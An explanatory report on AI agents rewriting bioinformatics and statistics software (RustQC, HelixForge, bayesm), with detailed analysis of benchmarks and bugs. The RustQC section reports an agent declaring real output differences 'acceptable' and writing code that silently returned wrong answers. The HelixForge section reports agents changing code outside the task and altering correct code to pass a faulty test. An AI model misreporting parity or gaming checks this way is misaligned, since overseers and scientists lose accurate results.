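Ewels had never written any Rust. *Introducing RustQC* (2026) describes how the project began as a slightly tongue-in-cheek experiment with dupRadar, one of the main causes of failures in the pipeline. Ewels asked Claude Code to rewrite it in Rust and left the agent running over lunch. The program compiled, and its output looked fairly solid. It also contained a very fast version of featureCounts, because dupRadar depends on it.

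Ewels then had Seqera AI, the company's assistant, search the pipeline's logs for other tools worth rewriting. By the end of the weekend, a beta version covered all fifteen tools. Ewels (2026), in *rewrites.bio*, dates this to February 2026. Ewels's similar attempts in 2025 soon failed, and Ewels credits the later success to better models and better agent software.

According to Seqera's *AI & Provenance* page, AI agents, mainly Claude and Seqera AI, wrote nearly all of RustQC's code. Neither that page nor Ewels's announcement mentions Codex, despite OpenAI's count.

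By 19 February, the beta looked finished, and Seqera's *Combined Benchmark* stated online that every output file matched that of the original tools. Its most impressive evidence was a comparison of 820,118 dupRadar values, 13 for each of 63,086 genes, with no mismatches. Genes without reads give zeros in both programs, so not all of the comparisons were informative. The initial work had taken days, but Ewels spent about another month bringing the output to parity.

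### The month of correction

Ewels relied on comparing outputs instead of reviewing the code line by line. The test harness grew with the program, from small benchmarks for single tools to a Nextflow pipeline with automatic tests. Finally, Ewels ran the whole rnaseq pipeline twice on the same data, once with the original tools and once with RustQC, and compared the results. Nextflow can reuse the results of unchanged steps, so Ewels could repeat the comparison without rerunning the alignment.

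A testing tool called nf-test checked that changes did not break what already worked. It stores a snapshot of a file's contents and reports an error if a later version of the program writes anything different, such as a number, a column heading or the file's name. Ewels used real public data for the comparisons, and many unusual cases appeared only in full-sized datasets.

Snapshots work only if a program writes the same file every time. preseq bases its estimates on random samples of the data, so RustQC calls the same C++ random-number generator as preseq. The same seed then gives the same samples, much as in HI.SIM. However, nf-core excluded some of Qualimap's report files from the pipeline's snapshots because they vary from run to run.

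The errors were typically small differences in numbers or formatting, and almost never crashes. The agent had nearly always identified them, but in trying to complete the task it drifted from its instructions and declared the differences "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". Ewels describes repeatedly running the pipeline, comparing outputs, convincing the model that the differences mattered, and telling it to fix them.

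Here the agent had the evidence but misjudged its importance, whereas in rustar-aligner it could not find the cause of the differences. Better tracing would not have helped here, and the source code lacks the information needed to judge that importance. Hundreds of organizations have built the old tools' output into their own verification systems, and a change that is harmless to a biologist may break one of them. Ewels therefore never let the model decide whether its own output was correct.

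The agent also had to be pushed to make the program stop with an error when it met something it could not handle. Otherwise, the agent tended to write code that silently returned a wrong answer.

### How close the results are

Seqera and Ewels have described RustQC's accuracy in several ways. In February, the project's home page had the heading "Identical Results". By early April the heading was "Matching Results", with the explanation "identical or near-identical". In the announcement of 2 April, Ewels calls the outputs both "functionally identical" and "near-identical". Seqera's *rustqc 0.2.1*, the description of the version released a week later, describes all outputs as "format- and numerically identical". The July case study calls them "numerically equivalent".

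"Identical or near-identical" fits the evidence best. The gene counts from featureCounts are byte-identical, according to Ewels. Five of the eight RSeQC tools give the same values in both of Seqera's test datasets. A sixth, junction_saturation, matches when it uses all the reads and varies slightly when it draws random samples of them. The remaining two differ on the large dataset:

| Measure | RSeQC | RustQC |
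|---|---|---|
| Strand undetermined (infer_experiment) | 6.70% | 10.52% |
| Reads fitting the main orientation (infer_experiment) | 92.13% | 87.63% |
| Mean TIN | 70.193 | 70.208 |
| Median TIN | 77.980 | 78.007 |

The difference in infer_experiment is deliberate. The original examines only 200,000 reads by default, and in a file sorted by position these come mostly from the first few chromosomes. RustQC uses all the reads, which should give a more representative answer. Seqera says the practical interpretation is the same. That is true for this sample, because both results are above the 80% threshold that nf-core's *Usage* guide sets for calling a sample stranded. But a sample near the threshold could pass with one program and fail with the other.

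Ewels and colleagues eventually accepted a difference in output for much the same reasons the agent had given for accepting others. They explained and published the difference, so users can disagree with the decision. However, *rewrites.bio*, Ewels's own set of principles for such projects, recommends making optimizations that change the output optional.

RustQC's average TIN scores closely match RSeQC's, but the two tools' output files differ. RSeQC scores every transcript, while RustQC gives each gene one score, based on its longest transcript. Seqera acknowledges larger differences for individual transcripts but does not report their size. These differences matter to researchers studying the decay of particular transcripts, but not to those who only want to know whether a sample has decayed.

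The first release also contained mistakes that the harness had missed. Seqera's *RustQC Changelog* (2026) describes version 0.1.0, released on 1 April, as numerically identical to the original tools. Version 0.1.1, released the next day, corrected the featureCounts summary and the inner_distance histogram. A week later, version 0.2.0 corrected the ending of a filename and changed how the program checks whether duplicates have been marked. Seqera fixed these small faults quickly, but the month of correction was meant to remove numerical and formatting differences of this kind.

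### What the 63-fold speedup compares

The headline figure comes from a run on AWS on 9 March. Seqera's *Benchmark Details* gives a total of 15 h 34 min for the old tools and 14 min 54 s for RustQC, so RustQC was about 63 times faster.

The total for the old tools assumes that they run one after another. A pipeline can run many of them side by side on different processors, so the wait depends mostly on the slowest. This is TIN, at 9 h 45 min, or 63% of the total. However, the rnaseq pipeline leaves TIN off by default because it fails so often. These two facts change the result considerably:

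| Old tools | Their time | RustQC's time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, one after another | 15 h 34 min | 14 min 54 s | 63 |
| All, side by side | 9 h 45 min | 14 min 54 s | 39 |
| Without TIN, one after another | 5 h 49 min | 14 min 54 s | 23 |
| Without TIN, side by side | 2 h 14 min | 14 min 54 s | 9 |

The side-by-side times are the best case for the old tools because they assume enough processors to start every tool at once. preseq is off by default. Without it, the third row falls to 5 h 10 min and a speedup of 21, while the fourth stays the same because dupRadar is then the slowest tool.

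The last two rows understate RustQC's speedup because its time still includes TIN. On the laptop, switching TIN off shortened the run by 38%. If it did the same on AWS, RustQC would need a little over 9 minutes, and the two speedups would be about 38x and 14x.

RustQC's time comes from a parallel run that kept an average of 1.7 processor cores busy. That run may also have been faster than usual. When Seqera timed the same file on AWS three times for each number of threads, the best median was 17 min 54 s, which would reduce the speedup from 63-fold to 52-fold. With a single thread, RustQC is 23 times as fast as the full set of old tools run one after another.

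The choice of computer matters too. In the February benchmark, run on a Mac, the old tools took about 2 h 5 min and RustQC about 5 minutes, a speedup of 25. The total for the old tools includes 20 minutes for TIN, which was estimated rather than measured. Seqera's *RSeQC Benchmarks*, another early page, estimated 45 minutes for TIN. On AWS, TIN actually took 13 to 29 times as long as these estimates, which accounts for most of the rise in the speedup from 25 to 63. Without TIN, the speedup is about 21 on the Mac and 23 on AWS, so a figure in the low twenties seems fairly robust for tools run in sequence.

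Some of the old tools' AWS timings are still puzzling. For example, infer_experiment samples only 200,000 reads, so its 7-second run on the Mac is unsurprising, but it took nearly 12 minutes on AWS. Seqera does not explain the difference, which has little effect on the total time.

For users of the pipeline, being able to run TIN at all may matter more than the speed. Many laboratories rent spot instances, cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at any time. Ewels writes that a TIN job can run for 8 hours, be interrupted, and have to start over. A 15-minute job is much less likely to be interrupted, and little work is lost if it is. However, RustQC used slightly more memory than the old read_duplication tool, peaking at 11.4 GB compared with 10.2 GB.

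### Limits and early use

In April, Ewels stated two main limitations of RustQC. The benchmarks focused on human data, and nobody had formally validated RustQC on other organisms or sequencing platforms. RustQC also includes only the features of the fifteen tools that the rnaseq pipeline uses. Someone who uses samtools for other tasks, for example, still needs samtools.

The July case study goes further on the first point. It states that Ewels validated the program on data from "several organisms and library preparations", but does not list them or give the results. This testing may date from after April, or Ewels may not have counted it as formal validation.

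Seqera also validated RustQC only against particular versions of the old tools, which continue to change. The comparison used samtools 1.22.1, but nf-core's rnaseq pipeline moved to samtools 1.23.1 in version 3.24.0, the same release that added RustQC as an option. The results may well be the same with both versions of samtools, but someone has to check after each update.

The pipeline still runs the original tools by default. Switching to RustQC takes one setting and is easy to reverse. The guide for version 3.26.0, which Li and colleagues consulted in July, labels the option experimental. In late April, nf-core's entry for RustQC in the Nextflow registry showed 11 downloads. This count probably excludes people who use RustQC within the rnaseq pipeline or install it another way, so it is a poor measure of total use.

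All the timings above come from Seqera, whose employee wrote the program. Seqera has published the pipeline that produced the AWS comparison, so other groups can repeat it on their own samples and computers.

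## Moving synthetic mutation data to the GPU with HelixForge

MinosAI's HelixForge plants known mutations in real reads to test variant callers. The standard program for this is BamSurgeon. MinosAI wanted HelixForge to be faster than BamSurgeon and to give better results, whereas Seqera wanted RustQC to reproduce the old tools' results.

### Why variant callers need an answer key

Nobody knows exactly which mutations a patient's tumour has, so it is hard to tell whether a variant caller has found the right ones. López-Cade, Gómez-Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Mutect2, Strelka2, and FreeBayes for Somatic SNV Detection*, ran three popular callers on samples from five ovarian cancers. Of the single-letter mutations reported by at least one caller, only 5.1% were reported by all three, and it was impossible to tell from the lists alone which caller was right.

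The team also ran the three callers on a synthetic tumour with 4,709 planted mutations, so they could count the mistakes. About 99.9% of the reported mutations were real, but the best caller found only 63.1% of the planted ones, and 31.1% were missed by all three.

A few real genomes, such as those from the Genome in a Bottle consortium, have carefully checked answers. BamSurgeon's instructions, copied in Project Awesome's *Bamsurgeon*, recommend looking for such data first. But a developer who needs a particular mutation at a particular frequency usually has to create the data.

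One way to make synthetic mutation data is to simulate reads from scratch, as HI.SIM does, but simulated errors only approximate those of a real sequencing machine. The other is to edit real reads, which keeps the machine's errors and the uneven coverage. If 30 reads cover a position and all have an A there, a program can add a G at a frequency of 40% by changing the letter in 12 of them. It records the mutation in an answer key. Frequencies like this are common in tumour samples, where only some cells carry a given mutation.

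### How BamSurgeon leaves a fingerprint

BamSurgeon takes the second approach. In *Combining accurate tumor genome simulation with crowdsourcing* (2018), Lee, Ewing and colleagues used it to build three synthetic tumours for a public competition that drew 204 submissions from 15 teams.

For each small mutation, BamSurgeon collects the reads that cover its position and edits some of them. It then launches the aligner BWA-MEM to find positions for the edited reads, and samtools and Picard for steps such as converting and sorting the files. In MinosAI's test, this took nearly 15 seconds per mutation.

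Realignment reproduces the placement errors that mutations can cause. In a repeated part of the genome, one changed letter can make a read fit another copy better, and an aligner would then put it in the wrong place. This happens with real mutations too, so a realistic test should include it.

But realignment also gives each edited read a new mapping quality, while its neighbours keep their old ones. Aligners calculate this number differently, with STAR's values going up to 255 and BWA-MEM's up to 60. If a different aligner produced the original file, or the same aligner with different settings, the edited reads may stand out. A machine-learning caller trained on such data could learn to recognize the unusual mapping qualities instead of the mutations.

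MinosAI found this pattern in nearly all of BamSurgeon's edited reads. The case study in the report by Li and colleagues does not define the pattern exactly or name the aligner used to produce the original file, so the pattern may be a weaker sign of editing in other data.

### First a better CPU version, then the GPU

The MinosAI team worked for about a month with GPT-5.5 Pro and Codex. The researchers set the goals, the tests and the order of work, and the agents did much of the programming and debugging.

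Before the agents wrote any GPU code, the team had them improve the existing BamSurgeon workflow and look for ways its output seemed artificial or inconsistent. They found that Picard overwrote the labels that group reads by sequencing run, that some tags no longer matched the edited reads, and that the planted insertions and deletions were too uniform. The workflow also lacked explicit checks on coverage.

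The team lists fixed mutation frequencies as another fault. This probably came from how they had set up the workflow, since BamSurgeon lets users choose a frequency for each mutation (Hawari, Hong and Biesecker, 2021, *SomatoSim*).

This work produced a stable CPU version as the reference implementation. The team then measured which stages took the most time and replaced them with code for NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU. HelixForge edits the reads in place without realigning them.

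The researchers chose this order because the agents were poor at planning. Without direction, they drifted into local improvements or unnecessary complexity. Broad instructions also led them to change code outside the task. Such changes are risky in a program that makes random choices, since drawing one extra random number can change every later choice.

The team's main safeguard was a test harness that ran both programs on the same genome with the same mutations and random seeds. Ho had required byte-identical files for HI.SIM, but HelixForge was supposed to produce different output, so the team compared measures such as the frequency of each mutation after every major change. They call this harness the most useful thing they built. They also kept design notes with the code so a new session or a newer model could continue the work.

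### What the test measured

The published test used one donor, HG005 from Genome in a Bottle, and a 10-million-letter (10 Mb) stretch of chromosome 20. Each run added 100 substitutions and 5 insertions or deletions.

| Average per run | BamSurgeon | HelixForge |
|---|---|---|
| Editing step | 1,556.9 s | 15.8 s |
| Whole run | 1,609.6 s | 27.0 s |
| Error in mutation frequency | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| Requested mutations found in the output | 99.7% | 100% |
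| Reads with the mapping-quality pattern | about 1,971 | about 0.4 |

HelixForge was about 99 times as fast at editing and about 60 times as fast overall. MinosAI says the editing figure is the cleaner comparison because the two programs share the finishing work. But the time outside the editing step also fell, from 52.7 to 11.2 seconds, so that work cannot have been entirely the same.

At a position covered by 30 reads, reducing the frequency error from 0.076 to 0.034 means being off by about one read instead of a little over two. The largest errors were in BamSurgeon's insertions and deletions, several of which almost disappeared from the output. For insertions and deletions, the correlation between requested and observed frequency rose from 0.80 to 0.99. Realignment may explain part of the difference, because a read that moves elsewhere no longer counts towards the mutation.

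The lack of a fingerprint follows almost directly from the design, since a program that does not realign reads cannot leave a realignment pattern. But a read edited in place keeps its old position and mapping quality even where an aligner would have moved it, which is a weakness of this approach.

Hawari and colleagues examined this problem for SomatoSim, their program for adding substitutions in place. When they realigned the edited reads, more than 99.5% returned to the same position. They warn that the remaining reads may matter in regions with very similar sequences. Insertions and deletions can disturb an alignment more than a substitution, and the HelixForge case study reports no comparable check for them.

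It also reports no test with a variant caller, although the data are meant for testing callers. Lee and colleagues ran such tests with BamSurgeon's larger rearrangements. The ranking of four callers stayed the same with a different aligner, and only the bottom two swapped places with a different cell line. A similar experiment could show whether HelixForge's cleaner data change how callers score.

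### Projecting to a whole genome

MinosAI did not time a whole genome. It divided 3.1 billion letters into 310 windows of 10 Mb and multiplied:

- **BamSurgeon:** 310 × 1,609.6 seconds is 5.8 days.
- **HelixForge on one H200:** 310 × 27.0 seconds is 2.3 hours.
- **HelixForge on eight H200s:** these averaged 3.6 seconds per window when working in parallel, which gives 19 minutes.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every window takes as long as the one on chromosome 20 and that joining the results takes no time. It also assumes 105 mutations per window. BamSurgeon's running time depends heavily on this number because the tool runs its chain of programs for each mutation.

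A synthetic tumour in *A database of simulated tumor genomes* has about 2.2 small mutations per million letters, or 22 per window. If BamSurgeon's editing time fell in proportion to the number of mutations, a window would take about 380 seconds. If HelixForge still took 27 seconds, it would be 14 times as fast, and the ratio would be somewhat higher if its time fell too. Its advantage would probably grow with more mutations than in the test.

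The comparison also depends on how many processors BamSurgeon gets. MinosAI projects the time for a large set of genomes on "a single worker", but BamSurgeon can run several processes at once, and López-Cade and colleagues ran it with 60. MinosAI's windows are independent, so 62 workers could process five windows each and finish in 2.2 hours, slightly sooner than one H200, if they did not slow each other down. Lee and colleagues give about 4 GB of memory per thread when BamSurgeon uses BWA, so 62 workers would need roughly 250 GB.

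People already use BamSurgeon for far more than the "small targeted regions" the case study says it suits. *high confidence somatic snv and indel*, a web page on a reference set of cancer mutations, describes using BamSurgeon to plant about 100,000 substitutions and 20,000 insertions or deletions for each of several datasets. At MinosAI's measured speed, one worker would need about three weeks for one such dataset.

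The case study does not give a cost per genome. One H200 did the work of about 60 BamSurgeon workers, so it saves money only if it costs less than about 60 times as much per hour as one worker. If a worker cost 5 cents an hour, for example, the H200 would have to cost less than about $3 an hour.

It is also unclear how much of the speedup comes from the GPU. SomatoSim runs on an ordinary processor, and Hawari and colleagues report that it planted 190 substitutions in about 44 seconds, 76 times as fast as BamSurgeon, which took 56 minutes. BamSurgeon took about 18 seconds per mutation in their test and 15 in MinosAI's, so the two tests are roughly comparable, although SomatoSim handles only substitutions.

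Most of HelixForge's gain may therefore come from skipping realignment and from no longer launching several programs for each mutation. MinosAI would have to time the same in-place method on a CPU to separate this from the GPU's effect, but the case study reports no such test.

### A faulty test and a faulty genome

At one point, the agents changed the GPU code to fix an error that was actually in the team's strand-balance audit. Sequencing machines read DNA fragments from both strands, so a real mutation normally appears in reads from both. Some callers treat a mutation that appears on only one strand as suspect, so the team used the audit to find planted mutations whose reads came too heavily from one strand.

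The audit reported an imbalance that did not exist. It checked only some of the reads, and this downsampling created the apparent imbalance. The case study does not explain how, but chance alone can do this. If 12 reads carry a mutation and each is equally likely to come from either strand, the chance that all 12 come from the same strand is about 1 in 2,000. If the audit keeps only four of them, the chance rises to 1 in 8. With four reads kept for each of 105 mutations, the audit would raise about 13 false alarms per run.

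The agents treated the failed test as proof of a fault in HelixForge. Running the audit on the donor's unedited reads can help check this, because if natural variants also fail, the audit is probably wrong. Without this check, an agent may keep changing correct code until it happens to pass.

Another error was harder to see because the faulty genomes looked plausible. The early code for insertions and deletions did not fully handle overlapping edits. The case study does not describe the faulty output, but a small example shows what can happen. Suppose a program should delete the third and fourth letters of the read ACGTTGCA and change the sixth, a G, to C. The correct result is ACTCCA. But the deletion moves the G to fourth place, so a program that still changes the sixth letter produces ACTGCC.

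Both results are valid DNA, so the file would cause no error message. But the mutation would be two letters away from its position in the answer key, so a caller that correctly reported what was in the reads would lose marks.

The team changed HelixForge to stop with a clear error whenever it cannot make an edit safely. The published test provides little evidence about such cases because it spreads 105 mutations over 10 million letters. If their positions were random, two would lie within 150 letters of each other in only about 15% of runs.

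The researchers also inspected the output themselves. Some files from both BamSurgeon and early versions of HelixForge were technically valid but contained patterns that a trained geneticist could recognize as artificial, so the team added several checks to HelixForge.

### Closed code and a hosted service

HelixForge's source code is proprietary, which also prevents other laboratories from helping to maintain it. MinosAI offers academics non-commercial access through a website and an API, which lets other programs use the service.

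Researchers can check whether each mutation in the service's output files is in the right place and at the requested frequency. They can also look for unusual mapping qualities and run variant callers on the data. But they cannot inspect how the program handles overlapping edits, or run it on their own computers to find out how much of the speed comes from the GPU.

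## Rewriting and extending the bayesm statistics package

bayesm is the only case study centred outside the life sciences. Economists and marketing researchers use this R package to work out what people want from the choices they make. Peter Rossi first published it in 2005 and still maintains it, and its package description, bayesm's *Bayesian Inference for Marketing/Micro-Econometrics* (2025), lists models ranging from ordinary regression to choices among several products.

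Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho had GPT-5.2 rewrite selected parts of bayesm in Rust, as a separate package so that Rossi would not have to maintain unfamiliar code. They then added two extensions. The summary table in the report by Li and colleagues also credits Rossi, but neither the case study nor the report's author list does.

MinosAI compared summary measures because HelixForge's output was supposed to differ from BamSurgeon's. Bai and Ho also had to compare summary measures, because bayesm's results come from random draws and even two correct programs give slightly different answers.

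### Random draws from a posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of an unknown number are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. In Bai and Ho's main test, 332 people each made 16 choices among five alternatives in a study of digital cameras. The model estimates a set of coefficients for each person, such as how strongly a higher price puts them off, and the average and spread of each coefficient in the population. For example, the posterior for the average price coefficient might be centred on −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

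With hundreds of people and several coefficients each, the posterior is too complicated to calculate directly. A sampler instead produces a long sequence of random draws from it, called a chain. The average of the draws estimates the posterior mean, and their spread estimates the posterior standard deviation. According to bayesm's *MCMC Algorithm for Hierarchical Multinomial Logit with Mixture-of-Normals Heterogeneity*, the package's main sampler updates each person's coefficients by a random walk. It proposes a small random change, then accepts or rejects it depending on how well the new values fit the data and the prior.

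Because each draw starts from the previous one, neighbouring draws are similar, and 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how much information is left. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give the formula for one chain as

ESS = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where N is the number of draws, ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring draws, ρ₂ the correlation between draws two places apart, and so on. If ρ₁ is 0.9 and each further correlation is 0.9 times the last, the divisor is 19. A chain of 20,000 draws is then worth about 1,050 independent ones.

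HI.SIM could write byte-identical files because the faster version made the same random choices in the same order. Faster statistical code often changes that order or rounds an intermediate result differently. Even a tiny rounding difference can turn an accepted proposal into a rejected one, and the two chains then diverge. Both can still be correct, because different samples can be valid draws from the same distribution.

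### A rewrite prompted with "continue"

The first prompt told GPT-5.2 to aim for exact parity, or for statistical parity where that was impossible, and to test on synthetic data. After that, Bai and Ho mostly typed "continue" until the agent reported it had finished. They then asked it to find and test optimizations, and again mostly typed "continue". bayesm suits this approach because most of its functions stand alone, so the agent could port them one at a time and compare each with the original. Prompting and guidance took less than five hours of engineers' time.

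The agent made the program faster by removing time-consuming setup work, avoiding repeated memory allocation, and keeping data inside Rust for longer instead of passing it back and forth to R. It also improved some of the mathematics. For example, the new code solves a set of equations using a Cholesky decomposition instead of inverting a whole matrix as the old code did. The decomposition splits the matrix into two triangular ones, so the code can find the unknowns one after another with less arithmetic.

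The agent was weaker at deciding what to work on. It spent a long time on tiny gains in one function while other functions still had easy improvements. When Bai and Ho asked for R and Python versions, it benchmarked them on different tasks from the Rust code, so nobody could compare the results. A person had to redirect it both times.

Bai and Ho timed the camera model with two chain lengths:

| Draws | bayesm | Rewrite, one thread | Rewrite, eight threads |
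|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 146.4 s | 63.3 s (2.31×) | 33.6 s (4.35×) |
| 200,000 | 564.4 s | 208.5 s (2.71×) | 59.3 s (9.51×) |

The run in the second row has twice as many draws and should take about twice as long, but bayesm took 3.9 times as long and the single-threaded rewrite took 3.3 times as long. Memory use may have contributed, since the program has to store the draws, but the case study includes no explanation. If bayesm's time had only doubled, the eight-thread speedup would have been 4.9 instead of 9.51.

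On four other functions, the rewrite was 2.5 to 5.8 times as fast with one thread. It was two to three times as fast when Bai and Ho used it to reproduce a published study of smartphone coupons. The case study's summary includes speedups of up to 20 times, but no speedup in its timing tables exceeds 9.51 times.

### What the 0.25 criterion allows

Bai and Ho accepted a version if each of its population means differed from the reference's by at most 0.25 times the reference's posterior standard deviation for that mean. For example, if the average price coefficient has a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 in the reference, the two estimates may differ by up to 0.025.

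Some gap is inevitable. The average of a chain differs from the true posterior mean by a random error of about 1/√ESS posterior standard deviations. When two independent chains have the same ESS, their errors combine, and the typical gap between them is √(2/ESS):

| ESS of each chain | Typical gap from chance | Chance that a correct rewrite fails on one mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.04% |
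| 1,600 | 0.035 | practically zero |

Whether a program passes therefore depends on the chain's ESS as well as on whether the program is correct. A correct program will sometimes fail at an ESS of 100, while at 1,600 a program can pass with an error several times larger than chance would produce.

The largest gap in the camera test, 0.237, barely passed. It came from the single-threaded rewrite with 200,000 draws. If both chains had an ESS of 400, a correct rewrite would produce a gap that large on a given mean about once in 1,200 attempts. Checking several means makes such a gap more likely, but still rare.

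The gap would be unremarkable if the chains had a much lower ESS. At about 140, for example, the gap would be only twice the typical size. The case study does not report the ESS of these runs, but 140 would be very low for the 160,000 draws left after the program discarded the start of the chain. In a simpler test with four coefficients, the random-walk sampler's worst ESS was 569 from four chains of 8,000 draws. At that rate, the camera run would have had an ESS of about 2,800. The camera model is harder to sample, but its ESS would have to be about twenty times lower than that to explain the gap.

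Longer chains should bring the rewrite's results closer to bayesm's, but the single-threaded version's largest gap grew from 0.177 at 100,000 draws to 0.237 at 200,000. The eight-thread version's largest gaps were 0.043 and 0.049. If Bai and Ho compared both versions with the same bayesm run, the two versions must have differed from each other by at least 0.188 on one mean at 200,000 draws. The cause could be a chain that had not converged or a small error in the single-threaded code. Several more runs with different seeds would show which, because chance errors change from run to run and a bug's effect usually persists.

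Even a real error of this size would do little harm to most users. If a bell-shaped posterior has the right width but its centre is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, a nominal 95% interval contains about 94.3% of the true posterior. The criterion is a reasonable limit on how far the means may move but a poor way to look for bugs, especially since it checks only the means and could pass a program that reported every posterior as half its true width.

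### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and its mass matrix

One of the two extensions added a new kind of sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). A random walk proposes changes in arbitrary directions, so it has to take small steps when there are many coefficients. HMC also uses the slope of the posterior. Mukherjee and Vats (2026), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, compare it to a ball rolling in a frictionless bowl whose lowest point is the most probable value. The sampler gives the ball a random push, follows it for several small steps, and proposes its final position as the next draw. This position can be far from the starting point and still have a good chance of acceptance.

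Bai and Ho added two versions. In one, the user fixes the number of steps. The other, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), sets the number for each draw by stopping when the path begins to turn back on itself.

Both versions need a measure of how wide the posterior is for each parameter, because a step that suits a wide posterior would overshoot a narrow one. HMC handles this with a mass matrix, which in the simplest case has one number for each parameter. The program multiplies the ball's momentum by the inverse of this number to calculate how far to move. Mukherjee and Vats explain that the ideal inverse mass is the posterior variance, the square of the standard deviation. The agent's code returned one divided by the variance instead.

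Take two parameters with posterior standard deviations of 9 and 1. The sampler draws random momentum with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the inverse mass. After multiplication by the inverse mass, a typical move is the square root of the inverse mass times the step size. With a step size of 1, the moves are:

| Inverse mass | Wide parameter | Narrow parameter | Steps to cover one SD of the wide parameter |
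|---|---|---|---|
| The variance (correct) | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for both | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| One over the variance (the bug) | 1/9 | 1 | 81 |

With the correct setting, each parameter moves by one of its own standard deviations, but the wide parameter barely moves with the bug. A larger step size would not fix this, because the narrow parameter would overshoot.

This is roughly what happened in bayesm's negative binomial model, a model for count data. One parameter, log_alpha, had a posterior about nine times as wide as those of the other parameters. It hardly moved throughout the run, while the narrow parameters jumped from one side of their posteriors to the other on successive draws.

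The jumping raised the ESS for two of the narrow parameters to about 3.6 times the number of draws, which looks like excellent performance. The ESS can exceed the number of draws when the correlation ρ₁ is negative, meaning that a draw that is too high usually comes before one that is too low. Their errors then cancel, and their average is more accurate than that of two independent draws. Vehtari and colleagues warn that such gains rarely apply to both the mean and the variance.

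The problem showed up in another diagnostic, R̂, which compares the variation within each chain with the variation across all of them and is close to 1 when the chains agree. Vehtari and colleagues recommend using the draws only if R̂ is below 1.01 and the ESS is above 400. For log_alpha, NUTS had an R̂ of 1.018 and an ESS of 224, while the ordinary sampler converged.

Bai and Ho confirmed the cause in two ways. They compared the sampler's learned settings with the true variances and found that every one was inverted. They also switched off the learning, which was meant to help the sampler, and used 1 for every parameter, as in the middle row of the table. In runs of 4,000 draws, this raised NUTS's worst ESS about fifteenfold, from 24 to 368.

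The same bug had been present in Bai and Ho's simulated choice models, but it had no visible effect because the parameters all had posteriors of about the same width. Suppose both parameters have a standard deviation of 3. The correct inverse mass is 9 for each, which gives moves of 3, while the inverted value of 1/9 gives moves of 1/3. Both moves are too small by the same factor, so the sampler's step size adjusts to be nine times as large and the sampler works as it should. NUTS passed every check on the choice models. With four coefficients, it produced 1.37 times as many effective draws per second as the random walk, and with eight it produced 1.45 times as many.

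A human programmer could easily have made this mistake, because the terminology is confusing. Lao (2026), in *The Universal Warmup Path*, notes that many libraries use the name "inverse mass matrix" for the quantity that should match the posterior covariance. *Selecting the Metric in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2019) uses the word "metric" instead, and its introduction first describes setting the metric equal to the posterior covariance, then using the inverse of an approximate covariance as the metric. An agent or person who combines code from two conventions can invert the matrix one time too many.

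### How simulation-based calibration works

An unsuitable mass matrix makes HMC slow, but it does not by itself change the distribution that the sampler eventually reaches. The agent's NUTS code also had an error in how it constructs the sampler's path, which made the draws come from a slightly wrong distribution. The case study does not describe the error further. Longer chains would not have removed the bias, and R̂ could not reveal it because all the chains had the same bias and so agreed with each other.

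Bai and Ho found it with simulation-based calibration, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced to test a sampler without a reference implementation. It works as follows:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value at random from the prior.
2. Use the model to simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
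4. Count how many of the posterior draws are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat the whole procedure hundreds of times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Suppose the true value is 0.8 and the sampler returns three draws, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.5. Two of them are smaller, so the rank is 2. With three draws, the rank can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a correct sampler should produce each a quarter of the time, because for any given dataset the true value and the posterior draws come from the same distribution. The true value is therefore equally likely to land in any position among the draws.

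One simulated dataset proves little. A correct sampler will sometimes put the true value far out in the tail of the posterior, because some datasets are unusual. A faulty sampler whose posterior is much too wide will nearly always include the true value and seem to do well. Over hundreds of datasets, however, the histogram shows both whether something is wrong and what kind of error it is:

- **Flat:** the ranks are consistent with a correct sampler.
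- **High at both ends:** the posteriors are too narrow, so the true value often falls outside most of the draws.
- **High in the middle:** the posteriors are too wide.
- **Tilted:** the draws are too high or too low on average. If they are too low, the true value exceeds too many of them and high ranks become common.

Neighbouring draws in a chain resemble each other, which also raises the ends of the histogram. Talts and colleagues therefore thin each chain, keeping only draws spaced far enough apart to remove most of this similarity.

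The NUTS histogram for one parameter in the hierarchical choice model was clearly tilted. The parameter belonged to the covariance matrix, which describes how much people's preferences vary and which preferences go together. The earlier tests had compared only averages. Three people with price coefficients of −3, −2 and −1 have the same average as three people with coefficients of −4, −2 and 0, but the variance is four times as large in the second group. A company that wants to offer different people different prices needs to know how much their coefficients vary.

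The faulty NUTS sampler had passed the 0.25 criterion, with largest gaps of 0.095 and 0.071 in the two choice models. Its R̂ was no higher than 1.002. After Bai and Ho had the path calculation corrected, the histogram became flat.

Calibration can also detect much smaller errors than the 0.25 criterion can. If the ranks are rescaled from 0 to 1, their average over 1,000 simulated datasets should be 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.009. If a sampler shifts every bell-shaped posterior by 0.25 standard deviations, the average rank moves to about 0.43, nearly eight standard errors away. A shift of 0.07 standard deviations would move it by about two standard errors.

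The main disadvantage is the computing time, since each simulated dataset needs a complete new run of the sampler. Talts and colleagues point out that the runs are independent, so a computing cluster can do many at once, and that even a few can expose a gross error. Each histogram also tests only one quantity, so someone has to choose to check a covariance parameter, as Bai and Ho did.

### HART and the correlation of 0.991

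The other extension changed the statistical model. bayesm can use people's characteristics, such as age and income, to help predict their coefficients. Its formula is linear, so each additional year of age changes the price coefficient by the same amount. An R package called bayesm.HART replaces the formula with decision trees. A tree might first separate people under 30 from everyone else and then split the older group by income, so it can represent sudden changes and effects that depend on a combination of characteristics.

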